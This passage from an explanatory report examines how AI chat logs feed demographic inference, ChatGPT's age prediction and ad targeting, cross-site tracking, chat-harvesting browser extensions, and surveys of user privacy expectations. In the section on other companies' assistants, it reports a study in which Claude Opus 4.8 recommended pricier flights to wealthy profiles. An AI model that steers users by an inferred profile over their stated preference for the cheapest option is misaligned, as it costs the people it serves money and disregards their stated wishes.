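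Appel and colleagues also compared what people asked for. Requests for translation and language learning were 6.4 times as common in Brazil as worldwide, and those for legal help were 5 times as common. Requests for help with job applications were 1.84 times as common in Washington, DC, as in the United States as a whole. Fitness questions were unusually common in Florida, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its warm climate. That is a reasonable guess, but the data can't confirm it because they show where requests came from, not who made them or why.

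Some of the activity may not reflect ordinary users. Utah had the second-highest usage index in the country, and a notable fraction of its conversations appeared to come from coordinated abuse. But Appel and colleagues concluded after further checks that this did not drive their results.

### What minimum group sizes protect

The smaller a group is, the more its average reveals about each member. If one of the five people covered by a table joined between two editions, a reader who knew this could work out a lot about that person. Providers therefore withhold results for small groups. Appel and colleagues removed any country, or any task within a country, with fewer than 15 conversations or 5 accounts. For groups of similar requests, they required at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

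Counting accounts as well as conversations matters because one person can have many conversations. Even so, a result that just meets the lower limit could come mostly from one user, with 11 conversations from one account and one from each of four others. At the higher limit, one user could still have had 251 of the 500 conversations.

Signals also protects users with differential privacy, according to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*. It adds a carefully measured amount of random noise to the published figures, so that including or excluding any one person makes no meaningful difference to them. This makes it hard to learn what a particular user typed, but anyone can still apply a group's average to one of its members, because OpenAI intends to publish those averages.

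Clio has no such mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of the system with invented medical chats and found that its layers of protection, including minimum group sizes, could fail and expose a targeted user's medical history. Outside specialists audited the live system for Anthropic and could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attack like theirs. Whether Clio protects users' privacy has become a more pressing question since August 2026, when Anthropic began a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with the system, now called Anthropic Insights.

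### Why a share of messages is not a share of users

People aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages, but they could easily be a much smaller share of users. If 30 of a service's 100 users are under 26 and send 20 messages a week each, while the other 70 send 10 each, the younger users send 600 of the 1,300 messages, or 46%. In that case, the starting estimate of the chance that someone is under 26 should be 46% for the author of a randomly chosen message, but 30% for a randomly chosen user.

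The gap can be large because some people use assistants far more than others. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, donors had an average of 162 conversations each but a median of 60. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. A sample drawn from all conversations would come mainly from heavy users.

Researchers can limit the influence of heavy users by restricting how much each person contributes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, included at most 20 conversations from each user and at most 250 users from each country. It left out countries with fewer than 50 users to protect privacy. It also left out people with fewer than five conversations, so the results exclude those who tried Copilot once or twice and gave up. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples for their work on education and occupation, one in proportion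 to how much people used ChatGPT and one with up to six messages from each user.

Appel and colleagues, who counted conversations, report that sampling by conversation or by user made little difference in Anthropic's earlier work. That may well be true of the mix of tasks, but it is less likely to be true of age if younger people use assistants more often.

In OpenAI's updates, the 2026 figures on first names are based on weekly active users, while the figures on people over 35 are based on messages. Multiplying the two to estimate how many users are women over 35 would give a number that describes neither users nor messages.

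### Guessing about one user from a published table

Suppose someone sees a single request for a translation on Claude, with no other information, and wants to guess the user's country. Brazil seems the obvious answer, since translation is 6.4 times as common there as worldwide. But that figure describes what Brazilians ask for, and the guess requires the share of translation requests that come from Brazilians. The two are connected by a simple formula:

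group's share of a topic = group's share of all conversations × how overrepresented the topic is in the group

Brazil accounted for 3.7% of all conversations, and translation was 6.4 times as common there as worldwide, so Brazil supplied about 24% of translation conversations. Guessing that a user who asks for a translation is in Brazil would be wrong about three times in four. The United States accounted for 21.6% of all conversations, so if its users asked for translations at the worldwide rate, it would supply almost as many translation conversations as Brazil.

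Washington, D.C., supplied about 1,800 of the 208,200 American conversations in the sample, or 0.9%. Job applications are 1.84 times as common there as in the country overall, so about 1.6% of American conversations about job applications come from Washington. Someone who inferred from a request for help with a CV that the user lived there would be wrong more than 98% of the time.

The differences between demographic groups on ChatGPT are even smaller. According to the published figures, 46% of messages from users with a bachelor's degree are about work, compared with 37% from users without one. If both groups sent the same number of messages, a work message would have a 55% chance (46 in 83) of coming from a user with a degree, compared with 50% for a message whose topic was unknown. If the provider already knew the user's age and occupation, the message would probably add even less, because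 the gap between education groups shrinks after controlling for other characteristics.

A provider that wants to label individuals therefore has to go beyond its tables and look at their accounts.

### Age prediction

OpenAI openly infers one demographic trait, age. Since January 2026, it has estimated whether the holder of a consumer account is under 18. At launch, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed the user's stated age and patterns of use over time among the signals, but did not mention conversation content. OpenAI's current help page does mention it, so what someone discusses with ChatGPT can now affect whether OpenAI classifies them as under 18.

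If the system flags a user as possibly under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens and tells the user by email and in the app. This version restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous viral challenges and promotion of extreme dieting. A parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can control some settings but can't read the conversations.

There is a strong case for predicting users' ages. A child can get past a registration form by typing a false year of birth. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the launch followed cases of teenagers becoming dangerously dependent on chatbots, some of them fatal. It also followed OpenAI's announcement that it would allow adults some previously restricted material, which made it more important to know who was an adult. OpenAI could instead check everyone's identity, but it would have to collect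 selfies or documents from hundreds of millions of adults. Prediction limits those checks mainly to the people the system flags.

OpenAI has not published an error rate for ChatGPT's age detection, and even a fairly accurate system could misjudge many people. Suppose that of 1,000 accounts registered to adults, 20 belong to minors. If the system detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it will flag 18 minors and 49 adults. Nearly three quarters of the people it flags will be adults, because there are so many more of them. On a service with 900 million adult users, wrongly flagging 1% would affect 9 million people. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults ended up in the teenage version after the launch, but it doesn't establish how many.

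OpenAI has also chosen to accept more errors of this kind by applying its teenage protections when the system is unsure of someone's age. The developers of Durham's HART similarly designed it to overestimate risk, but a wrong label there could deny someone the chance to avoid a criminal record. An adult mistaken for a teenager by OpenAI's system loses access to some content and can get it back, while missing a vulnerable 14-year-old could be much worse.

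When a misclassified adult appeals with a selfie or an identity document, the images go to Persona, an identity-checking company. In Italy, Persona may require both. It deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once Persona has verified someone's age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Where the option is available, people can also avoid prediction by verifying their age in advance. Anyone can email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

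An adult who appeals has to hand over a photograph of their face or an identity document to correct a guess about their age that they never asked for. Biometric Update, a trade news site, criticises OpenAI for promoting the check as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition. A selfie may also produce another estimate, which could again be wrong for an adult who looks young. An identity document avoids that problem but reveals more personal information.

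Still, this is a better arrangement than most people get with commercial segments. Users can see their age category in their settings, are notified when a prediction changes it, and can challenge it. OpenAI could also learn about its errors from appeals, but counting successful appeals would miss every misclassified adult who didn't appeal and every teenager the system failed to detect. To measure both kinds of error, OpenAI would have to verify the ages of a random sample of users, including people the system had never flagged.

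## How chat logs are used to target advertising and how they are sold

A company can make money from what it knows about people by selling logs, segments, or access to segments. A buyer of logs can read the messages. A buyer of segments gets a list of people with a label attached to each, as Experian's clients do when they send in their customer records. When a company sells access, it keeps the logs and labels and shows the buyer's advertisements to people in the segment. The advertiser can reach young parents, for example, without learning who they are, at least until they respond.

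OpenAI sells advertisers access to its users, though in a looser form than a Mosaic audience. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and by August had expanded to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Only adults on the Free and Go plans see the advertisements, and OpenAI uses age prediction to exclude people it thinks are under 18. The advertisements are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers.

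### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

The current conversation is the main signal for choosing an advertisement. Someone who asks about recipes may see one for meal kits or grocery delivery. OpenAI uses a custom language model to interpret what a user wants over several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A budget mentioned earlier in the conversation could therefore affect which advertisement appears.

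Advertisers supply "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant. To test this, Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, ran two advertisements for the technology news site 404 Media, both warning ChatGPT users that OpenAI hires people to read chats. Cox's hint described people who were discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT itself, or current technology and AI. Search engine advertisers can bid on exact words, but OpenAI tells advertisers that hints only guide the matching and do not guarantee that an advertisement will appear in a particular conversation.

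The matching is sometimes wrong. SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, tested commercial questions in ChatGPT. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, reports that about one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the question. A wrong match does the user little harm and leaves no label unless the user clicks on the advertisement.

If personalisation is on, OpenAI can also use past chats and memory to choose advertisements. Its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, describes one setting for personalised advertisements in general and another for past chats and memory. Users who turn off personalisation still see advertisements, but OpenAI chooses them based on the current conversation and basic context such as general location and language. Temporary chats have no advertisements. Free users can remove advertisements altogether, but they then get fewer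 messages and lose some tools, such as image generation.

OpenAI also records which advertisements people hide or engage with, and stores a list of topics to make advertisements more relevant. Users can view this list, whereas they can seldom see what a data broker has stored about them. They can also delete the list, although deleted data can stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days. These topics are the closest thing in ChatGPT to the interest labels that Neumann and colleagues tested, but OpenAI has not published an accuracy figure for its topics.

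When several advertisements are eligible, OpenAI runs an auction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes it as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. The paper does not give OpenAI's formula, but in the textbook version each advertisement's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a travel company bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and a bank bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5. The travel company wins with a score of 2.4 to the bank's 2.0, and pays 2.0 ÷ 0.8, or $2.50 a click.

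A user's identity can change this result. Advertisers can upload lists of people and multiply their bids for anyone on them by between 0.1 and 10. If the bank doubles its bid for people on its list, its score rises to 4.0, and it wins and pays 2.4 ÷ 0.5, or $4.80. Two people in the same town could therefore ask the same question and see different advertisements if the bank has only one person's email address.

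### Lists of people that advertisers upload

An advertiser can create what OpenAI calls a custom audience by uploading a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which are codes that identify individual phones. OpenAI compares the list with its users' accounts, and the advertiser can then restrict a campaign to matching users, exclude them, or adjust its bids for them. Cox notes that this is fairly standard in online advertising, but that many of ChatGPT's billion monthly users may not know about it. OpenAI's help page doesn't include uploaded lists in its section on the signals behind advertisements, and elsewhere refers only to advertisers' "targeting selections".

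Advertisers can upload the addresses as they are or hash them first. Hashing turns an address into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. The same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. This hides from OpenAI the addresses of people who don't have an account, but OpenAI still recognises everyone who does. Meta hashes addresses when an advertiser uploads them unhashed. Cox asked whether OpenAI does the same and got no answer, but a spokesperson said that OpenAI deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

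An advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users to restrict a campaign to a list or adjust bids for it, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. Only people with a ChatGPT account count, so the uploaded list usually has to be much longer. Providers also set minimum group sizes when they publish totals, though Anthropic's limits are much less strict than this one. The rule prevents an advertiser from targeting an advertisement at a single person.

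In July 2026 OpenAI required at least 25,000 matches for any use of a list, but it later dropped this minimum for lists used to exclude people, the trade news site PPC Land reports. Short exclusion lists usually have a harmless purpose, such as not advertising a mattress to someone who bought one last week. But an advertiser can also use one to withhold an offer from a small group of people, who have no way of finding out about an advertisement they never saw.

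### Whether advertisers can choose a demographic segment

OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* lists location, platform and custom audiences as the ways advertisers can target ads. There is no option for age, gender, income or interests, or for demographic segments such as Upmarket Commuters. OpenAI has also promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting".

Advertisers can use location in place of some of the missing options, by choosing states, cities and, in some places, postal codes. An advertiser with a copy of Acorn or Mosaic knows which postcodes contain the households it wants. If it selects the postcode from the earlier example, where 70% of adults have high incomes, most of the adults it could reach there have high incomes, and OpenAI has not inferred anybody's income. This geodemographic targeting probably works less well in ChatGPT than by post, because a location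 based on an internet address may be wrong by several postcodes, and because high earners are more likely to pay for a plan without advertisements.

Advertisers can also target by platform, for example by showing a campaign only in the iPhone app, and a user's platform gives some indication of income. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica found in 2018 that owning an iPhone predicted high income in the United States better than owning any other branded product they looked at. Knowing whether someone owned one, they could tell high-income from low-income people 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

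Advertisers decide whom to put on the lists they upload, so a list can represent any segment they choose. A bank knows its customers' ages and could upload a list of those over 60. It could not upload a list of pensioners bought from a data broker, because OpenAI's advertising terms require the data to come from the advertiser's own dealings with people and bar data from brokers or data marketplaces, according to the marketing company Digital Applied (2026). If OpenAI enforces this rule, it keeps out most of the inaccurate segments that Neumann and colleagues tested. Enforcement may be hard, since a file of email addresses does not show where the advertiser got them.

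Context hints could select a demographic group as a side effect. An advertiser who asks for conversations about choosing a retirement home will reach many older people, along with their children. OpenAI's model may also learn demographic patterns that no advertiser requested. Advertisers can pay for advertisements aimed at purchases or other results, and OpenAI chooses which ones to show partly by expected outcome. If women buy a product more often than men, a system that predicts purchases from past chats could advertise it mainly to women without storing a label for gender. If the system associated technical questions with men, as Llama did, it would show women who write software the wrong advertisements, and the advertiser could not detect the mistake from its totals.

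### What advertisers learn

OpenAI says that advertisers never receive users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations, and that it never sells user data to advertisers. Advertisers see totals for views, clicks, spending and purchases, and OpenAI does not show them which people on an uploaded list matched. Nothing in Cox's test advertisements contradicted these statements.

Advertisers can still learn something from a click, because they can put tracking codes in the links behind their advertisements. Suppose a lender runs one advertisement for conversations about paying off debts and another for conversations about buying a home, with a different link for each. When someone clicks on one and fills in an application, the lender has the person's name and knows which advertisement they came from. It hasn't seen the chat, but it can make a good guess at the subject and store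 that guess with the customer's record. This gives the lender something close to a segment label without OpenAI breaking its promise.

OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. Debt is not among its examples of sensitive topics, and the company allows some financial and health companies to advertise if they meet stricter criteria. It is also hard to decide which conversations count as being about personal health. A question about which vitamins to buy may not be about an illness, but the person asking may well have a reason they would rather keep private.

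### The cookie that links other websites to ChatGPT

Data also flows from advertisers' websites to OpenAI. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (2026), a security researcher who publishes as Buchodi traced how this works on an Android phone.

When someone uses ChatGPT in a browser, the site generates a random identifier. OpenAI's servers sign a short-lived token that ties the identifier to the person's account, and the browser exchanges the token for a cookie that lasts a year. Companies that advertise on ChatGPT put OpenAI's code on their own websites to measure results, much as they do with code from Google and Meta. When the same browser opens one of those websites, it requests the code from OpenAI and sends the cookie with the request, so OpenAI can connect the visit to the ChatGPT account. The code has a setting that leaves out identifying information,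 but this doesn't prevent the connection, because the browser has already sent the cookie by the time the code loads.

On Buchodi's own phone, 12 shopping and services websites sent the same identifier to OpenAI, including the furniture shop Wayfair and the course provider Coursera. Buchodi also examined several months of traffic covering 936 advertisers' tags on 1,029 websites. The tags sent the address of each page without any search terms, but some addresses named a medical condition, a debt service or a form for people considering a lawsuit. OpenAI doesn't place advertisements next to conversations about a person's health, but it may know from another website that the person has been reading about a disease.

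The code also collects details that visitors enter or that the page already holds. It hashes names, email addresses and phone numbers, and sends the country, region, city and postcode in readable form. The code found identifying details by itself in 685 cases, and advertisers deliberately supplied them in 255. A list of forbidden fields keeps out passwords, card numbers, dates of birth and diagnoses. Of the 881 tags whose settings Buchodi could see, 638 had automatic matching turned on.

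The postcode matters most for segmentation, because an assistant's logs usually don't contain an address. It was the field the code collected most often from forms, though only 100 times, on 28 websites. If OpenAI matched an account to a postcode this way, it could look up the local averages or a commercial segment for that postcode. Nothing in Buchodi's findings suggests that OpenAI does this, and a postcode in a delivery form may be someone else's, such as the user's mother's.

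Buchodi shows that OpenAI can make the connection, but not how OpenAI uses it. Measurement alone could explain the design, because counting how many people bought something after seeing an advertisement requires linking the two. But Buchodi also found that 12 of 30 identifiers appeared at more than one advertiser, and one appeared at ten. A record like that would help in choosing advertisements as well as counting sales. The data brokers in the Australian tests worked from similar browsing records and often got people's age and sex wrong, but a company that also has the chats could check the two against each other.

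The mechanism does not work in any browser on an iPhone, because Apple's software blocks the kind of cookie it uses. Buchodi did not test it in Chrome on desktop computers. Only about one in five ChatGPT sessions set it up. It also works on people who are logged out, tracking them by device.

OpenAI's cookie policy lists the cookie under analytics, and OpenAI asks for consent to analytics and marketing separately, so someone who accepts analytics but refuses marketing would still get it. Buchodi asked OpenAI why, and customer support replied without answering the question. OpenAI may also learn about browsing more directly through Atlas, the web browser it released in October 2025. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* describes Atlas as part of a race between AI companies to capture data about what people do online.

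### How Europe differs

OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so it advises advertisers to avoid custom audiences there. An advertiser in France can target advertisements by conversation and location, but a customer list is of little use. OpenAI does not name the United Kingdom in this exception, and has launched advertisements there.

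*Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an arrangement that fits the European rule, though it doesn't name the countries. Under this arrangement, OpenAI picks advertisements from the current topic, the user's rough location and the type of device, and uses nothing from earlier chats until the user agrees to personalisation. In the United States, personalisation is on until the user finds the setting and turns it off. If most people never change a setting, OpenAI will hold advertising topics for most of its American Free users and relatively few of its European ones.

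### Who sees the advertisements

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI's system chooses advertisements, but they can create accounts and record which ones appear. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations based on 335 prompts and received 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers. That is fewer than three advertisements per hundred conversations, far below the one in four that SE Ranking found, presumably because SE Ranking asked only the kind of question shoppers ask.

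Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get advertisements, whatever their race. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of an advertisement by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 would multiply them by 0.98 fifty times, or by about 0.36. If accounts at $50,000 saw an advertisement in 4% of conversations, accounts at $100,000 would see one in about 1.5%. Because 0.98 is a rounded figure, the true ratio could be anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985, and the odds for the richer accounts could be between 0.28 and 0.47 of those for the poorer ones.

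The researchers designed the accounts around the demographic characteristics of neighbourhoods, so a "low-income account" is one with the characteristics of a neighbourhood where the typical household earns less. ChatGPT showed more advertisements to accounts associated with poorer neighbourhoods. Concluding that it shows more to poorer people within any one neighbourhood would be the ecological fallacy again.

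Nobody outside OpenAI knows the cause. Advertisers may have chosen certain locations, or the auction may have priced some audiences differently. The researchers' conversations may also have differed between accounts in ways that affected how many advertisements appeared. None of these explanations requires OpenAI to have estimated anyone's income, and the researchers do not claim that it deliberately targeted poorer users.

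The gap is probably wider among real users, because people who pay for Plus or Pro see no advertisements, and people with more money are more likely to pay. A simulated account on a free plan doesn't capture this. Seeing more advertisements is a small harm by itself, and advertising pays for a service that people would otherwise have to buy or do without. It would matter more if the advertisements in poorer areas were also for different products, such as expensive loans. Communicate Online reports only that the advertisements leaned heavily towards consumer goods.

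The researchers found no significant effect of race, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question. The study covers 127,000 conversations, but those from one account share the same location and history, so the effective sample size for comparing groups of people is closer to 91. Divided evenly among four racial groups, that would be about 23 accounts each.

Researchers who study Meta's advertising have a stronger method for inferring race. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used North Carolina's voter records, which include race. The researchers uploaded an audience made up of, for example, white voters from one media market and Black voters from another. Meta doesn't report the race of the people who saw an advertisement, but it does report their market, which reveals their race because the researchers chose the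 audience. A similar test of ChatGPT would probably break OpenAI's rule against data from third parties, which also excludes brokers' lists.

### Other companies' assistants

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features, typed or spoken, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see in its apps. It gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and might then see hiking groups or advertisements for boots. People who used the assistant could not opt out. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health or ethnic origin for advertising. It initially left out the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

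Unlike a remark to ChatGPT, a remark to Meta's assistant can contribute to an advertising system that already sells access to demographic segments and has years of other information about the same person. Meta's advertisers can choose people by age, gender and interests, with restrictions in the United States on advertisements for housing, jobs and credit. Meta usually knows a user's age from the profile, so chats are more likely to add interests and plans than basic demographics.

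Google shows advertisements with AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, using its existing search campaigns and auctions. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) noted that in January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app. Search Engine Land reported about two months later that Gemini still had none and that Google had not ruled them out. Microsoft shows advertisements in the answers from its Copilot assistant.

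Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes the campaign Anthropic ran before the February 2026 Super Bowl with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

An assistant without advertisements can still treat people differently according to a profile. Researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave 13 models fictional user profiles with financial and job details and ran 325,000 experiments. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average to wealthy profiles than to poor ones, though no advertiser had paid for this. The model was given the profile, much as ChatGPT is given its memory of a user, and apparently used wealth to infer what the person wanted.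 Some wealthy travellers do prefer a more expensive direct flight, but someone who asks for the cheapest flight has already stated a preference. OpenAI's assurance that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers doesn't address this problem, because the influence comes from the profile.

### Logs that leave the provider

Companies other than the provider can obtain chats. Contractors read some chats for OpenAI in a programme called Project Lily, which 404 Media revealed in 2026, but they do not buy the logs. Software on a user's computer can also copy conversations, and the provider's promises do not cover what happens to those copies.

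In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free Chrome extension with more than six million users, was copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several other assistants. When a user opened one of these assistants' websites, the extension added a script to the page that intercepted traffic between the browser and the assistant. It collected the prompts, answers and timestamps, even when the VPN was off. The publisher had turned on this collection for everyone through an automatic update in July 2025, and users could stop it only by removing the extension. Koi found the same code in seven more of the publisher's extensions, which brought the total to over eight million users.

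The publisher is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker, and said in its privacy policy that it shared browsing data with BiScience for commercial purposes. This is closer to selling logs than anything OpenAI does. People whose chats went to a broker had no topics page to view and no setting to change. Their messages may also have included details of colleagues, patients or relatives who had never used an assistant. The extension was also advertised as warning people before they shared personal information with a chatbot.

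Other companies, such as Profound, sell marketing firms estimates of how often people raise a subject with AI assistants. The estimates rely on panels of users who have agreed to let a company record their activity, including their prompts. Buyers get totals for each topic, not a named person's messages, so the product is closer to OpenAI's Signals than to a leaked log.

A panel company that also asks members about their age, income and household can break the totals down by group. It can then calculate the likelihood ratios that a provider can't get from its logs alone, and use them to guess which groups people outside the panel belong to. The ratios may not hold outside the panel, because people who let a company record their chats in return for money or vouchers may have lower incomes than other users and may avoid subjects they would otherwise discuss.

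Logs can also change hands when a company fails or is sold. Privacy policies commonly allow the company to pass personal data to a successor, and OpenAI's has included such a clause. For example, the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its most valuable asset was the data of about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million after promising to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. About 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion by the time a judge approved the sale in June. Most of the others had no say in who bought their data.

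## What users know and expect

Like 23andMe's customers, people who use AI assistants can agree to share information without agreeing to everything that can be inferred from it or done with it. Suppose a woman asks an assistant how to feed a newborn on a tight budget. She has consented to disclose that she has a baby, but she may not have considered that the provider could infer that she rents her home or is a single parent. Even if she doesn't mind the provider guessing, she may object to a lender using the guess to target ads.

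A person can agree to disclose a fact without agreeing to have an unstated trait inferred, and can agree to the inference without agreeing to have the trait used or sold. A study of one kind of consent is therefore weak evidence about the others. Whether a click on a settings page counts as valid consent is a legal question. Researchers have mostly studied what people know and what they say they would accept.

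### Disclosing a fact

*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports a survey of 267 chatbot users in the United States, recruited through social media, friends and colleagues. On 1-to-5 scales, participants averaged 2.38 for reading privacy policies, 2.30 for feeling well informed about how chatbots handle data, and 1.98 for confidence that chatbots handle it responsibly. About 61% were uncomfortable sharing personal information with a chatbot.

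The researchers also asked which types of information people would hesitate to share. Nearly 95% chose credit card numbers and 70% chose medical information, but only 29% chose income, 15% age and 11% gender. People were least cautious about the traits marketers use to define segments. The question covered only disclosure, so someone willing to state their gender might still dislike having a model infer it. The sample was young and well educated, so the percentages could be quite different among other users.

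Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a month (*Hoovered up as a data point*, 2025). They asked how willing people would be to share 12 types of information if it were relevant to the task. About half would not share their credit score at all, but only 28% would refuse to share their budget and purchases. A budget is good evidence of much of what a credit score measures, so some people who would withhold their score would still share information that could be used to guess it.

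Many also misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting chats would do. About 36% thought that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their chats. About 76% expected deleted chats to be permanently erased right away, although OpenAI normally kept them for 30 days. Only 61 of the 211 had known that they could opt out of training, and 15 had done so.

Conversations are more direct evidence of what users share than surveys, which record what people think they would share. In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot conversations that users had turned into public links (*Chatbot Confessions*, 2026). Their model found private data, most often locations and names, in 8.1% of 100,342 conversations. Long conversations contained private data 2.5 times as often as short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in long conversations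 came in the final quarter. The researchers suggest that people grow less careful as a conversation goes on, but people drafting a letter or a form may also leave the names and addresses until last.

The 8.1% is a rough figure, since the model's judgements matched those of experts 77.5% of the time. It is also far below the 34.5% of messages in which Zaman and Garimella found personal information, partly because they counted remarks about habits and moods and had people's whole histories. These users chose to create a link, but many probably didn't expect strangers to find it through a search engine, so their behaviour is evidence of disclosure but not of informed consent to publication.

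### Having a trait inferred

People can't meaningfully agree to an inference they don't expect. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could anticipate inferences by showing 240 American adults short texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight traits. Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each trait. They identified the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

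One writer remarked that after turning 30 "folks respected me driving them around more", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. Participants then tried to rewrite each text to hide the trait. One changed the remark to giving people rides, but the model still inferred the occupation. The participants' rewrites hid the trait 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's. Users therefore can't rely on wording a question carefully to keep a trait private.

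Once participants knew which trait the model had inferred, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four texts they saw, and 28% were not concerned about any of them. The texts were invented and described other people, so participants may have cared less than they would about their own chats. But the survey had already made clear that it was about privacy, which may have raised their concern. Models also infer traits more easily from invented text than from real conversations, so participants may have been right to doubt some of these inferences.

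In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) came closer to the real situation by showing 18 American ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories. The software extracted facts from each participant's messages, then used them to draw conclusions in six categories, including identity, relationships and goals. For example, from a request for help with a sick-leave email, it might conclude that the user feels under pressure at work. Each participant rated about a dozen of these conclusions. They chose half themselves, and the software chose the rest for being sensitive.

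Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, and one participant compared the inferences to a journal. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. A participant whose chats suggested that she might be socially isolated said, "Oh, my God, it knows."

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 12 intrusive inferences that people had expected scored 3.17 for comfort, while the 23 surprising ones scored 1.74. If this holds more widely, providers could reduce discomfort by telling people in advance what they infer. This finding also makes the results of Wang and colleagues more worrying, because people who can't anticipate inferences will often be surprised by them.

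Errors also caused discomfort. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences that they considered inaccurate and 15 that they considered accurate. In one case, the software took a detail from a job advertisement that the user had pasted in and treated it as a fact about the user, much as the system that Zhang and colleagues tested inferred marketing experience from an invented cover letter. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. This doesn't contradict the poor results of models that guessed people's age or education, because a statement such as "may feel work pressure while sick" is vague enough for many people to recognise themselves in it.

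The 18 participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and willing to upload their chat histories to a research tool. People who would refuse may react differently.

### Having the trait used or sold

Monteiro and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. The table gives the average answers out of 5, with the two categories that differed most.

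| Inferences | ChatGPT uses them to improve conversations | Advertisers use them to target advertisements | Other companies' tools use them to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

People may accept an inference but still reject some of its uses. Many of the details that distinguish household segments, such as whether someone has a partner or children, would probably count as information about relationships, which people were least willing to pass on.

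Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, appear to contradict this. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's chats with an organisation. The scenarios varied in the recipient, the purpose and the conditions of sharing. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or the purpose was research or personalised advertising, made no detectable difference to how acceptable people found the sharing. They found it more acceptable if they had consented, or if the chats had been anonymised or stripped of personal details.

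The two results are compatible if people care mainly about whether their data leaves the service they chose, as it did in every scenario that Tran and colleagues wrote. Monteiro and colleagues found their largest gap between ChatGPT and everyone else, and participants gave advertisers and other companies' tools identical ratings for 137 of the 215 inferences. OpenAI's arrangement falls in between, since the company uses what it knows to choose advertisements but does not give advertisers the chats. Neither study asked about exactly this arrangement, and people might accept it more readily than the 2.58 in the table suggests.

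People worry more about sale to outsiders. Malki and colleagues described ten possible events to their British participants and asked whether they had thought of each one before and how much it concerned them.

| Scenario | Had considered it before | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on chats | 76% | 9% |
| The company's staff read chats | 40% | 25% |
| Police use chats as evidence | 46% | 29% |
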